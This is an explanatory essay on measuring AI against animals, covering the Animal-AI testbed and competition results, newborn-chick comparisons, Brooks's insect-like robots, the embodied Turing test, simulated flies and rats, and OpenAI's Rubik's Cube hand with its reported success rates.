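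A chick that only guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row, so repeating the test soon rules out luck. But the chick could still be following a simple rule that happens to work every time, such as always going to the nearest screen. To check for this, the experimenter needs a trial in which the rule and the ability being tested lead to different choices. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a screen too small for the object to fit behind. It adds that experimenters often count only an animal's first attempt at a new set-up, because an animal may otherwise learn which movements bring food without understanding why.

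*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes an unusually strict test of object permanence. Researchers raised eight chicks in virtual surroundings where nothing ever passed behind anything else. When an object then moved behind a screen, all eight spent more of the first minute of searching by the correct screen. Seven also did so on harder "invisible displacement" trials, in which the chick could not see the object move. The chicks could not have learned before testing that hidden things come back, but the tests ran over several days, so the later trials were not entirely new to them.

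### Turning a hidden-food test into a simulation

The Animal-AI environment recreates animal intelligence tests in a video game engine. The agent is a ball one unit wide on a walled square floor 40 units across. Experimenters add green or yellow spheres as food and build the apparatus from walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes and blocks. Some walls and tunnels are transparent.

The agent sees through one forward-facing camera and also receives its own speed. At each step it can push forwards, push backwards or do neither, while turning six degrees left, six degrees right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. It can climb ramps and push boxes, but it can't jump or hold anything. Its score is

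R = food collected − penalties − t/T,

where t is the number of steps it has taken and T is the time limit. If a green sphere is worth one point and the agent reaches it after 40% of the time, it scores 0.6. Green food ends the test, while yellow food lets the agent go on collecting. Red spheres and red areas of floor cost points and end the test, and orange areas cost points for as long as the agent stays on them. The agent passes if its score is above a threshold, which the designers usually set so that it has to collect all the food it can.

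In one hidden-food test, the agent sees the food, a green sphere, in the middle of a red area. The simulator then turns out the lights by sending the agent a black image, and the sphere rolls behind a wall on the left. The agent has to work out where the food went and get there without touching the red floor. In other tests it must choose between two sides. A laboratory experimenter would stop the trial once an animal had chosen, but here the agent's choice is final because it starts on a blue platform and cannot climb back up after rolling off.

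The simulation removes some problems of animal research, such as smells, fear and unintended cues from the experimenter. But it creates another problem, because a new neural network, unlike a laboratory rat, can't already move around obstacles. The designers therefore gave developers a "playground" for training agents with the same kinds of object as the tests, and included easy tests to check basic skills.

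The testbed has 900 tests, made up of 300 tasks in three versions that differ in details such as the agent's starting position. The tasks fall into ten equal categories: finding food in the open, choosing the better reward, getting around obstacles, avoiding danger, spatial reasoning, coping with changed colours and shapes, moving in the dark, object permanence, comparing quantities, and causal reasoning, which includes using objects as tools. Beyret and colleagues say that nematode worms can solve some of the easier tests, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solve the hardest. A total score therefore does not correspond to the level of any one animal.

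### The 2019 competition

Sixty teams spent four months preparing agents for the Animal-AI Olympics. They knew which objects could appear and could train on any arrangement of them, but they did not see the tests. *Challenge Accepted* (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019) explains that this put them in the same position as the animals, which do not know the tasks in advance either.

The match was not exact. According to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, entrants also had the names and short descriptions of the categories, and could run their agents on 300 representative problems and see a score for each category. A team could therefore, without seeing the hidden tests, fit its agent to them to some extent.

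The table combines results from the Animal-AI Olympics competition website with those that Crosby and colleagues give for a hand-written program that only steers towards food-coloured pixels and away from danger-coloured ones.

| Type of test | Tests | Passed by best entry | Average of top ten teams | Colour-following program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | 9 | 9 (100%) | 66% | – |
| Y-maze | 69 | 61 (88%) | 76% | 73% |
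| Food inside a cylinder | 9 | 7 (78%) | 48% | 0% |
| Radial maze | 27 | 16 (59%) | 29% | 7% |
| Lights go out | 90 | 52 (58%) | 44% | 29% |
| Changed colours and shapes | 90 | 49 (54%) | 36% | 27% |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | 16 (53%) | 34% | 32% |
| Comparing quantities | 90 | 45 (50%) | 43% | 41% |
| Escape from an enclosure | 18 | 9 (50%) | 27% | – |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 12 (44%) | 31% | 41% |
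| Detour around a barrier | 36 | 12 (33%) | 12% | 0% |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | 7 (26%) | 17% | 0% |
| Object permanence | 90 | 23 (26%) | 9% | 0% |
| Tool use | 90 | 10 (11%) | 2% | at most 1% |

The T-maze, in which the agent cannot see both arms at once, was the only type of animal experiment that any entry solved completely. The T-maze study cited on the website used *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Entries also solved six introductory categories, such as driving to food directly ahead.

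Some of the better results are less impressive than they seem. The best entry passed 88% of the Y-maze tests, but a program that only follows colours passed 73%, so following colours is enough to pass most of them. The best score for comparing quantities was exactly 50%, the same as guessing between the two compartments. The detour, spatial elimination and object permanence tests are more informative because following colours never solves them. In a spatial elimination test, for example, the agent sees no food in the open and should infer that it is behind the only wall that could hide it.

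The column for the best entry also makes the field look stronger than it was, because different teams led different categories. Crosby and colleagues measured generality by how much each entry's scores varied between categories. For an average score p, the largest possible standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which occurs when an agent passes everything in some categories and nothing in the others. A more general agent with the same average has a smaller standard deviation. Only the scores of the top two entries, Trrrrr and ironbar, varied little enough to fall on the general side of the researchers' dividing line.

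Trrrrr and ironbar both used reinforcement learning. Trrrrr's developer, Denys Makoviichuk, also gave his agent a small reward for moving upwards, so that it would look for ramps. Even so, ironbar had the best result on the ramp tests, with 10 of 27.

### Children, Dreamer-v3 and language models

Beyret and colleagues had put human performance on the tests at close to 100%. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) checked this with 52 children aged six to ten, who played 40 of the tasks online, four from each category. The researchers compared the children with 30 competition entries that could at least find food in the open.

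The children earned 61% of the available points on average, against 34% for the entries. They did about as well as the entries at finding food and choosing rewards, and significantly better in the other eight categories. Trrrrr and ironbar each outscored only about a fifth of the children. But the average child scored below the average pass mark, so these tasks are harder than the designers had assumed. Still, at least six children passed each task.

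The test conditions gave each side different advantages. The children had twice as much time and could learn from one task to the next, which the entries could not. The entries received their speed directly as numbers, which may explain why the best two beat the average child on some tasks in the dark. The children's results did not clearly improve with age but did vary with video game experience, so their scores partly reflect how well they handled the controls.

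In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2025), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later tested Dreamer-v3, a program that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and uses those predictions to choose actions. They trained it for 25 million steps on one of the three versions of each of the 300 tasks, then tested it on all three versions, so it had practised on a third of the exact tests and on close variants of the rest. Even with this practice, it would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, just ahead of a hand-written program in 27th. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning program, would have finished 61st with the same training, one place behind an agent that moved at random.

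The study describes children as 47 times more likely to pass than the random agent, but this figure is a ratio of odds. If the random agent passes a test 5% of the time, its odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 47 gives odds of about 2.5, or a 71% chance. On the same assumption, the ratios for the two leading 2019 entries (about 22) and Dreamer-v3 (6.5) correspond to 54% and 26%. Voudouris and colleagues think more training or a better sequence of tasks could raise Dreamer-v3's score. Too little training is unlikely to fully explain that score, because ironbar had only 20 million steps, though it also received sharper images (84 by 84 pixels instead of 64 by 64).

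Language models have taken some of these tests too. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had models that accept images control the agent, and the models did worse than children. This result is weak evidence about current models, because scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 have risen sharply since then. But those gains may not carry over to Animal-AI, where food rolls and falls, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based.

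### Chicks and algorithms with the same upbringing

When a machine does worse than an animal, it may learn less well or may just have had different experiences. The Newborn Embodied Turing Test tries to separate these explanations by raising chicks and training algorithms in matching environments. It is much narrower than the embodied Turing test that Zador and colleagues proposed, which compares a machine with a whole animal.

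Chicks suit this experiment because they can walk on their first day and need no parental care. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, used data from 23 chicks that hatched in darkness and lived alone in chambers with two display walls. For a week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the test, one wall showed this object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour from the old angle. Pixel by pixel, the unfamiliar object was therefore usually more similar to what the chick had seen before. A chick that still went to the familiar object must have recognised it from the new angle.

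The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber and raised 312 simulated agents in it, each for a million steps. The agents received no food or other outside reward. Each learned from one of three "curiosity" algorithms, which reward an agent for seeing something new or hard to predict.

All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. Across the new views, 87% of the chicks recognised their object, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which Pak and colleagues interpret as recognition tied to one viewpoint.

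A second version of the test varied the background as well as the viewpoint. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* reports that every chick recognised its object against new backgrounds, but that no simulated chick did, whichever learning algorithm it used.

These differences are large, but the test does not measure vision alone. Chicks want to be near a familiar object, while the agents in the first study had learned to seek novelty. An agent that recognised its object from every angle might still go to the other one because it was more novel, and the test would count this as a failure. Pak and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar vision networks learned to recognise objects across views in these surroundings. The failures may therefore be due partly to the agents' goals or to how they turned vision into movement.

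Giving the chicks and agents the same upbringing also doesn't account for evolution. Natural selection has shaped the chick's brain for recognising things, while each agent's network starts with random connections. The experiment fairly compares what each learns from the same week, but a developer could reasonably reply that the chick began with a large advantage from evolution.

### Passing by a shortcut

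An agent that practices on many similar arenas can score highly without learning the general skill. Beyret and colleagues showed this for navigation with two agents that used the same learning algorithm. One trained on randomly generated two-by-two mazes, and the other trained among randomly placed walls and never saw a maze. The maze-trained agent solved 99% of new two-by-two mazes, but only 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of scrambled ones and 41% of circular ones.

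The other agent's results were 64%, 70%, 53% and 39%. The researchers stress that its score fell much less as the mazes became less familiar, but it never outscored the maze-trained agent. Varied training made its score a better guide to how it would do elsewhere.

The comparison with children found similar signs of shortcuts. Agents that could drive to food in an ordinary arena did significantly worse when only the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling changed. In another pair of tasks, the agent had to get round a Y-shaped fence to reach food. Trrrrr passed when the food was inside the Y, but did very badly when the agent and the food swapped places. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* treats the swap as irrelevant to the skill. The fence result is less convincing than the colour test, because the average child's score also fell, from a pass to around the pass mark,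 so the second version may simply be harder.

Animals also take shortcuts. For the radial maze, which has several arms around a central hub, the website cites a study of two species of shore fish that used "algorithmic behaviour" as well as memory. A fish that always enters the next arm along will visit every arm without remembering where it has been. Animal-AI records the agent's position at every step, so researchers can check for such habits as well as looking at the score.

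The designers guard against shortcuts mainly by testing each ability in many different ways, because a trick that happens to pass a few tests is unlikely to pass many varied ones. They also say that a result reflects both an algorithm and its training, so developers must disclose what they trained on. Disclosure has mattered more since the competition because the 900 tests are now public, which is also why Crosby and colleagues planned a new hidden set. A high score on the public tests from a system with undisclosed training would now be much weaker evidence than the same score in 2019.

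### Failing because of eyes or controls

A failed test can also be misleading. The entries that beat the colour-following program overall averaged 31% on the tests of support and gravity, against the program's 41%. Researchers who watched recordings saw that many agents ignored food in the upper half of their view, probably because food in their training arenas had mostly been on the ground. The test could not show whether these agents understood falling objects, because they never recognised the food.

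Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent had to press a button to release food. Their hand-written program could find the button, but the rays it used to sense objects did not show which side to press, so it did no better than chance. An agent with a camera could see the coloured side, and Dreamer-v3 learned the task.

The designers guard against this mistake with easy tests of basic skills. If an agent always finds food in the open, it can evidently see the food and move to it, so its failure to look behind a wall is better evidence that it does not reason about hidden food. This approach seems sound, but the easy tests must cover every basic skill that the hard ones need, and the missed food overhead shows that they did not. Tool use is the least informative category for judging what an agent lacks. Children also did badly at it, although they use tools every day,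 so the simulated version must require something besides an understanding of tools.

### How much of an animal the arena tests

No animal has provided a baseline in the arena, so comparisons with crows or chimpanzees depend on experiments with real apparatus. A direct comparison may be possible, since chimpanzees have navigated a different virtual world to find hidden fruit, according to Voudouris and colleagues.

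Even then, the comparison would cover only a small part of what an animal does. A crow that pulls up food on a string has to grip the string, keep its balance and stay alert to danger, whereas the Animal-AI agent pushes a block with a body that cannot fall over. The designers chose a simple body so that clumsy movement would not hide an agent's reasoning, which makes sense for studying object permanence or spatial reasoning. But the simple body also makes a perfect score weak evidence that the same program could control a robot in a kitchen, where handling the objects may be the hardest part.

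*Articulated Animal AI* (2024) gives the agent limbs instead of a ball for a body. Running the same hidden-food tests with both bodies would help to separate problems with movement from problems with remembering where the food went, since an agent that finds the food as a ball but fails with legs has trouble with movement.

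## Matching a whole animal, from insects to dogs

The Animal-AI tests check one ability at a time and give the agent a body that cannot fall over. Some researchers want a stricter test, in which a machine must match everything a simple animal does, including moving, finding food, avoiding danger and coping with unfamiliar surroundings. No machine has yet matched even an insect, but researchers have reproduced parts of several animals.

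### Brooks's insect-like robots

Rodney Brooks spent the late 1980s at MIT building small robots that behaved somewhat like insects. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that AI researchers had been wrong to start with programs that reasoned about facts someone had typed in. He wanted to start with complete machines that sensed and acted in the real world, then add abilities one at a time. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he wrote that such a "Creature" must respond in time to changes around it, keep working when conditions shift a little, pursue several goals and have some purpose.

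Brooks argued mainly from evolution. He dated the first single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to about 550 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Evolution took very long to produce animals that could move and sense well, and little time to go from those animals to writing, so he concluded that reasoning and language are fairly simple once the older abilities exist. *Intelligence without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) also argues from the precursors of human intelligence.

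The dates are weaker evidence than they seem. By Brooks's figures, 84% of the time had passed before vertebrates appeared, so much of it went into evolving complex cells and bodies. The time an ability takes to evolve also depends on both how much it helps a species survive and how hard it is to build.

Brooks built his robots' control programs in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors. The bottom layer of his first robot, Allen, treated nearby objects as if they pushed it away, so Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then it moved away. A second layer made it wander in a new direction about every ten seconds, and a third made it head for distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the lower ones kept running, so Allen still avoided obstacles while it explored.

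Herbert, a later robot, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from desks. Its arm was controlled by 15 behaviours that sent no messages to each other. The arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. Herbert would therefore take a can that a person handed to it, although nobody had programmed that case. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat. Squirt weighed about 50 grams, hid in dark corners and moved towards noises a few minutes after they had stopped. Its program took up 1,300 bytes.

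These robots showed that simple rules can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. They are poor evidence that anyone had matched an insect, because Brooks reports no success rates and no comparison with a real insect. Squirt sought dark corners, as a cockroach does, but it did not have to find food, escape a predator or recover from an injury.

Audiences often told Brooks that a small change to the surroundings would make his robots fail. He replied that testing a machine on the most obscure case, a habit he called "puzzlitis", leads designers to add complexity that makes it less reliable in ordinary use. This defence is reasonable for a robot that collects cans but poor for a driverless taxi, because the taxi's rare cases include school buses and police officers directing traffic.

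Other critics doubted that the approach would lead much further. David Kirsh replied in 1991 with *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, and *Brooks*, a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, objects that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore internal representations. Brooks had a partial answer in Toto, a robot that assigned a small program to each landmark it met and linked neighbouring ones, so that it could find its way back to a chosen place without a central map. But these linked landmarks are still a kind of representation, and remembering a route is much simpler than reasoning.

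In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for research on complete agents, and proposed operating systems and databases as test beds because experiments there are cheaper. The later success of language models supports Etzioni on where general-purpose programs would appear first, but leaves open whether those programs can control a body. Brooks's own approach did lead to useful machines. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, though none of them matches the abilities of a whole animal.

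### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a written conversation. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and colleagues proposed an "embodied" version that a robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. Each species has its own test. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees.

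The proposal lists three features that animals share. They move around and act on their surroundings with a purpose, they behave flexibly using skills they were born with or learned from little experience, and they use little energy. Training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to power a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, for about 5,700 years. That comparison leaves out the energy used over the course of evolution and the fact that a trained model can serve millions of people. The rule for passing concerns only behaviour, not energy use, so a simulated squirrel that needed a warehouse full of computers could still pass.

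Zador and colleagues suggest building artificial versions of worms, then flies, fish, rodents and primates, all of which neuroscientists already study closely. Even worms steer towards food and away from threats, combine information from several senses and return to earlier locations. Fish and mammals have more elaborate versions of these abilities and add new strategies. Researchers would compare each artificial animal with recordings of the real one and could do most of the work in simulation before building robots.

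The ladder of species rests on two claims about the route to human-level AI. The first is that most of the work is in matching animals' perception and movement, after which the step to human intelligence would be "considerably smaller". This applies the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox to planning research. The second is that a system that faithfully reproduces one species might be easy to adapt to another, because evolution quickly adapts old skills to new surroundings.

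Progress since 2023 has complicated the first claim. Language models have learned to write software and prove theorems without first being able to move as well as a mouse, so much of what people call higher reasoning evidently does not require animal-level movement. A defender can reply that the models learned from text by people with bodies, and so benefited from physical experience they never had. That may be true, but developers still produced some abilities without completing the earlier physical stages. The claim remains plausible for abilities that text describes badly, such as judging how hard to grip a wet glass.

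The second claim has hardly been tested. Adapting a controller from a rat to a squirrel that jumps between branches would be much stronger support for it than adapting one from a rat to a mouse, which would be weak support because the two animals' bodies are so similar.

### LeCun's cat and Brooks's dog

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Zador's co-authors, has made the cat the best-known yardstick of this kind. In February 2023 he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reached the human level, and that a house cat had far more common sense than any language model, according to Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*

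LeCun's view had not changed by late 2026. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he told a conference in July that no machine could do what a house cat does. After an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk claimed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November, pointing to the lack of level 5 cars and of robots that could match an untrained eight-year-old, and added, "let's not talk about cats" (NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026)).

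LeCun blames the kind of data language models learn from. He estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone. Assuming 16,000 waking hours, that is about 1.7 million bytes a second. But the argument fits cats less well than children. A cat hunts competently before it is a year old, and a chick recognises objects within days, so much of their ability must be innate. Zador and colleagues make the same point, which suggests that training on more video might not be enough to match a cat's abilities.

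One reply to LeCun's November post was that a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has had 17 years of training. Another was that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Both have some merit, although driving well in chosen cities doesn't demonstrate general ability. A larger problem is that LeCun has never defined a test for matching a cat. A cat can't drive or load a dishwasher, so a robot might do both and still fail to jump onto a shelf, and nobody has said which result would decide whether it had matched the cat.

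On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not appear before 2048. He also predicted that an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, for which no day repeats another, would not appear before 2030. He commented at the time that many people thought the dog-like robot already existed, but that "we are not at all there", and he reprinted the comment without an update in January 2026. Both predictions were still open when he reviewed his list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in mid-2026.

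A prediction of "not before 2048" is wrong only if the robot appears before then, so Brooks would be right even if it never appeared. Someone would also have to judge whether a robot qualified. People readily see loyalty in machines, and after an hour a visitor might think a robot was faithful because it followed its owner around and wagged a tail, so an owner who had lived with it for a year would be a much better judge.

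### Simulated flies and rats

The closest match to an animal on Zador's ladder is a simulated body with a learned controller. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a model of a fruit fly with 67 body parts and 102 degrees of freedom, or separate ways its parts can move. They based its shape on detailed images of a real fly and added simplified rules for how air pushes on the wings and how the feet grip.

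Neural networks then learned to control the body through reinforcement learning, with rewards for staying close to recorded movements of real flies. The simulated fly could walk and fly along complicated paths when it received commands for where to go. A second network learned to issue these commands based on input from simulated eyes, so the fly could keep its height over bumpy ground and steer along a winding trench.

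This is a good reproduction of how a fly moves, but it leaves out nearly everything that determines where a fly wants to go, such as hunger, smell, courtship and the memory of bad food. The flight controller also started from a built-in wingbeat pattern and learned to adjust it, so it did not discover flapping by itself.

Diego Aldarondo and colleagues did similar work with rats in 2024. They filmed freely moving rats with several cameras, reconstructed their posture in three dimensions and trained a network to make a simulated body follow the same movements. At each step the network received the body's current state and the real rat's next posture, and computed the forces needed to move the body into that posture. It could also imitate movements not in its training data.

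The researchers had recorded brain activity from the same rats. Activity inside the network predicted activity in two movement areas of the brain better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. This is interesting evidence about what those areas compute, but weak evidence of whole-animal competence, because the controller needs a recording of a real rat's movements to follow, and that rat had already decided whether to groom, rear up or run.

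In 2020, Josh Merel and colleagues described an earlier simulated rat that had to choose more of its own actions. It learned to jump over gaps, search a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl and tap a ball twice with the right delay, using rewards that the researchers had designed for each task. A real rat has no set list of tasks and has to decide for itself when to stop searching a maze and hide.

### Simulations built on the fly's wiring

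Another approach starts from the brain. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned most of it into a working simulation. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses that charge and fires when the total crosses a threshold. In simplified form,

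τ · dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + I,

where v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ its resting level, I the input from other neurons and τ the time over which the charge leaks away. The wiring diagram supplied the number of connections between each pair of neurons and whether they excite or inhibit.

When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. These are impressive results for a model based on wiring alone. But the simulated neurons are silent until someone activates them, all of them follow the same simple rule, and the model has no hormones, hunger, learning or body.

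In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body and presented it as an emulated brain that produced several behaviours. But the brain model supplied simple commands, such as how fast to walk and when to turn, while separate controllers worked out the leg movements. In a real fly, much of the leg control happens in a nerve cord that works somewhat like a spinal cord, and the wiring diagram of the brain does not include it. A convincing walk in such a video is therefore mostly evidence about the walking controller. A simple check would be to shuffle the connections in the brain model and see how much of the behaviour remains.

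Having an animal's wiring diagram does not guarantee that researchers can predict its behavior. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but they still cannot use it to predict everything the worm does.

### Bees and learning from few examples

Flexible behaviour depends on learning quickly, and honey bees are good at it. Wen Wu and colleagues reported in 2013 that bees rewarded with sugar learned to tell five Monet paintings from five Picassos, and showed some ability to do the same with paintings they had not seen. AI forecasters have compared bees with image classifiers on such tasks, partly to check their estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain.

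The scores need converting before anyone can compare them. In a common test for classifiers, the program sees five labelled pictures from each of five new categories and then sorts further pictures. A well-known method of 2017, prototypical networks, got 68% right, where guessing would get 20%. A bee choosing between two pictures gets 50% by guessing. With the correction

(score − chance) / (1 − chance),

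the classifier's 68% becomes 0.6, and a bee would need to choose correctly 80% of the time to equal it.

On that scale the bee and the 2017 program are roughly comparable, and newer classifiers do much better. But the program had already trained on 38,400 labelled pictures from other categories, while the bee had its evolved abilities and a few weeks of foraging experience. Which of them learned from less depends on how one counts that preparation, a difficulty that Chollet's measure of intelligence shares. The test also covers only a small part of what the bee did. With a brain of about a million neurons, the bee had to fly to the pictures, land, drink, find its way home and remember to come back.

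### Why better parts do not make a better runner

*Why Animals Can Outrun Robots*, a 2024 paper by Samuel Burden and colleagues, compared engineering with biology in the five systems a runner needs: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. With few exceptions, the engineered part was as good as the biological one or better. Animals still ran better overall. They were more agile, had greater range and coped better with rough ground and damage; a cockroach, for example, can lose a leg and hardly slow down.

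The paper attributes the gap to integration. Muscle acts as a motor, a brake and a spring, and it contains its own sensors. A robot needs a separate part for each job, and every part adds weight and wiring. The comparison also uses the best engineered parts from many machines, and no actual robot has them all. A motor that performs well on a test bench may need a battery too heavy for the legs.

The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in 2026 ran on a prepared road. Burden and colleagues were asking about everything a runner has to cope with, so the record does not contradict their finding. That finding is probably the best argument for testing robots against whole animals, since a benchmark for each component would have put the robots ahead.

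### Whether the inside has to match

Zador's test looks only at behaviour. In 2025 Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed a stricter "NeuroAI Turing Test", in which the activity inside the machine must also resemble activity in a brain. Two brains of the same species differ, so they do not ask for an exact match. The machine passes if

D(machine, brain) ≤ D(brain, another brain),

where D is a measure of how different two patterns of activity are.

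Their reason is that two systems can behave alike but work by different mechanisms. This matters a great deal to anyone modelling the brain, because a program that produces the right behaviour by the wrong mechanism doesn't explain how the animal does it. It could also matter to engineers. A machine that recognises food the way an animal does might be more likely to keep behaving like the animal in untested situations.

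However, it seems a mistake to require internal similarity for competence rather than report it as a separate result. A robot that searched collapsed buildings as well as a rat would be just as useful if its internal workings were nothing like a rat's. The measured similarity also depends on which neurons researchers record and how they calculate D, and networks with quite different designs can predict the same brain area about equally well. Aldarondo's simulated rat resembled the brain in the areas studied but could not choose what to do next.

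### What a workable test would need

The embodied Turing test has no agreed list of behaviours and no scoring rule. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will want to test different things, from limb control to social life, and say that funders and large research organisations could standardise the tasks, with robotics competitions as a model. The recordings they want to use exist for several species, but a recording only shows what an animal did in one cage, and a machine that replays it may not be able to do anything else.

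A second objection is that animals are specialists. A beaver can build dams but can't jump through trees, so passing a test based on one animal may not show that a machine could pass another, let alone work in a kitchen. Zador and colleagues answer that almost all animals share the core skills that underlie these specialties. If so, a test should give those core skills most of the weight. A test based on beavers, for example, should give more weight to walking over wet logs than to building dams.

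Zador and colleagues also dispute the common claim among engineers that nobody builds better planes by studying birds. They reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that planes were never meant to fly as well as birds do. Someone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to watch how birds do it. This is a good defence of studying animals, but it also implies that a machine can be extremely useful without passing the test, as planes are, so a failed test is weak evidence about a machine's economic value.

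Brooks's requirements for a Creature and the rule that Feather and colleagues propose for brains suggest how to make a test of behaviour precise. Researchers could choose one species, such as the rat, and publish in advance a list of what rats do over several days and how often. They would then measure how much healthy rats differ from each other on each item and require the machine to fall within that range. Crude measures would make the test too easy, since a toy car can match a rat's average speed. Testing a few mice as well would help show whether the measures are detailed enough, because mice should fail.

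If judges watch clips instead, the test needs many clips. Even if judges pick out the machine exactly half the time, no better than guessing, it takes about 270 independent clips to be 95% confident that the judges' true accuracy is below 55%.

An average over the list would hide fatal gaps. A simulated rat that walks, grooms and climbs perfectly but never drinks would score well, though a real rat that never drank would die within days. Even small failure rates add up. If a rat's day required 20 different things to go right and a machine managed each 95% of the time, it would get through the whole day only 36% of the time. The score should therefore include how long the machine keeps going without human help.

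The test would also need unexpected changes to distinguish flexible behaviour from imitation. After a few days, the organisers could move the food, block a familiar route, make the floor slippery or disable one leg, and compare how quickly the machine and the rats recover. Developers should not know these changes in advance, and would have to disclose their training data. A simulated body would be enough for most of these tests, but only a physical one can show whether the machine copes with friction, wear and dirt that the simulator leaves out. Brooks suspects that current training methods are meant to remove these effects from the problem, and treat robots as "just apps with legs and arms".

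## Success rates in robot handling of objects

The usual measure of how well a robot handles objects is its success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes a set task, such as putting a cup on a plate. Success rates can be hard to interpret because the same robot policy can succeed in more than 90% of attempts and then in none after someone moves the objects.

### OpenAI's robot hand and the Rubik's Cube

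A five-fingered robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube made headlines in October 2019. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) presented the hand as a step towards general-purpose robots.

A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces of the cube to turn. A neural network learned only how to carry out each step with the hand's fingers, by either rotating the top face 90 degrees or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. Another network estimated the cube's position from three camera images, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

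OpenAI trained the networks entirely in simulation, and the one that moved the fingers had the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice, according to *Cube Controversy*. Nobody could model the friction and springiness of a real cube exactly, so the developers varied them. Training began with a single simulated cube, and whenever the network did well enough, the software widened the range of sizes, weights and friction. The network also had a memory, which let it adjust to a particular cube. In simulation, its flips became about 1.6 seconds faster over an attempt.

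In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues tested each version ten times with the same scramble. To save work, they gave the hand a solved cube and had it apply the scramble, which is about as hard as undoing it. The full sequence required 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. An attempt ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step.

| Training | How the system sensed the faces | Reached halfway | Completed |
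|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic widening, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic widening, longer | Sensors in the cube | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic widening, longest | Sensors in the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic widening, longest | Cameras | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The announcement gave success rates of 60% for scrambles that need 15 rotations and 20% for a "maximally difficult" scramble that needs 26. Both figures come from the same ten attempts, and the 60% is the share that got halfway. "Maximally difficult" is also an overstatement, because only about three positions of the cube need 26 quarter turns, and a randomly chosen scramble is almost certainly not one of them.

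Gary Marcus called the announcement misleading. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, he mainly objected that the hand had not learned the solving algorithm. He thought a title about "manipulating" the cube would have been more accurate. *Cube Controversy* adds that critics objected to the sensors in the cube and to the hand's inability to do anything else. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* replies that a hand that doesn't drop things is a much greater achievement than a program that solves the puzzle.

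Purpose-built machines had already solved the Rubik's cube in under a second, so the new part of OpenAI's result was the hand's dexterity. OpenAI's announcement did say that the moves came from Kociemba's algorithm, but most readers would take "solving" to include working out the moves. More seriously, the announcement gave the success rates of 60% and 20% without saying that they depended on a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the sequence.

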